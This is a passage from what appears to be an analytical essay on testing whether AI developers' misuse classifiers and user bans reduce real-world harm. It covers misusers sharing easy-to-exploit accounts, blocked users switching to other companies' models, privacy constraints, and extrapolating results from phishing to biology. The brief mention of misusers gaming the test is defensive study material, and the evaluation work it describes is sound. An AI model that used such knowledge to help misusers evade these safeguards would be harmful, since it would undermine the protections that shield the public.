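Misusers who learned that some accounts were easier to exploit might buy or share them, which would raise the 120 and make the new classifier look better than it is. Short trials and quiet launches reduce this risk. The developer also can't see what happens when a blocked user leaves for another company's model, so the test measures help from one assistant, not harm in the world. If several developers agreed to compare coded versions of payment or device identifiers, they could count how many blocked users sign up elsewhere within a few weeks. That would give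 a first measurement of the switching share, which was a guess of 60% in the market-wide calculation.

Privacy terms also keep the test from including accounts whose conversations the developer doesn't store, and reviewers would have to read some innocent people's messages.

Accurate predictions about phishing would not show that a biology modifier of 0.06 is right, because a phishing campaign takes hours and a biological project may take months, which leaves more chances for bans and repairs to interrupt it. Developers could narrow the gap by repeating the test on increasingly long misuse, such as a single scam message, a week of malware development and a month-long fraud. If the predictions were accurate for the scam message, 1.5 times too optimistic for the malware and three times too optimistic for the fraud, a modeller would have good reason to raise the biology figure well above 0.06.
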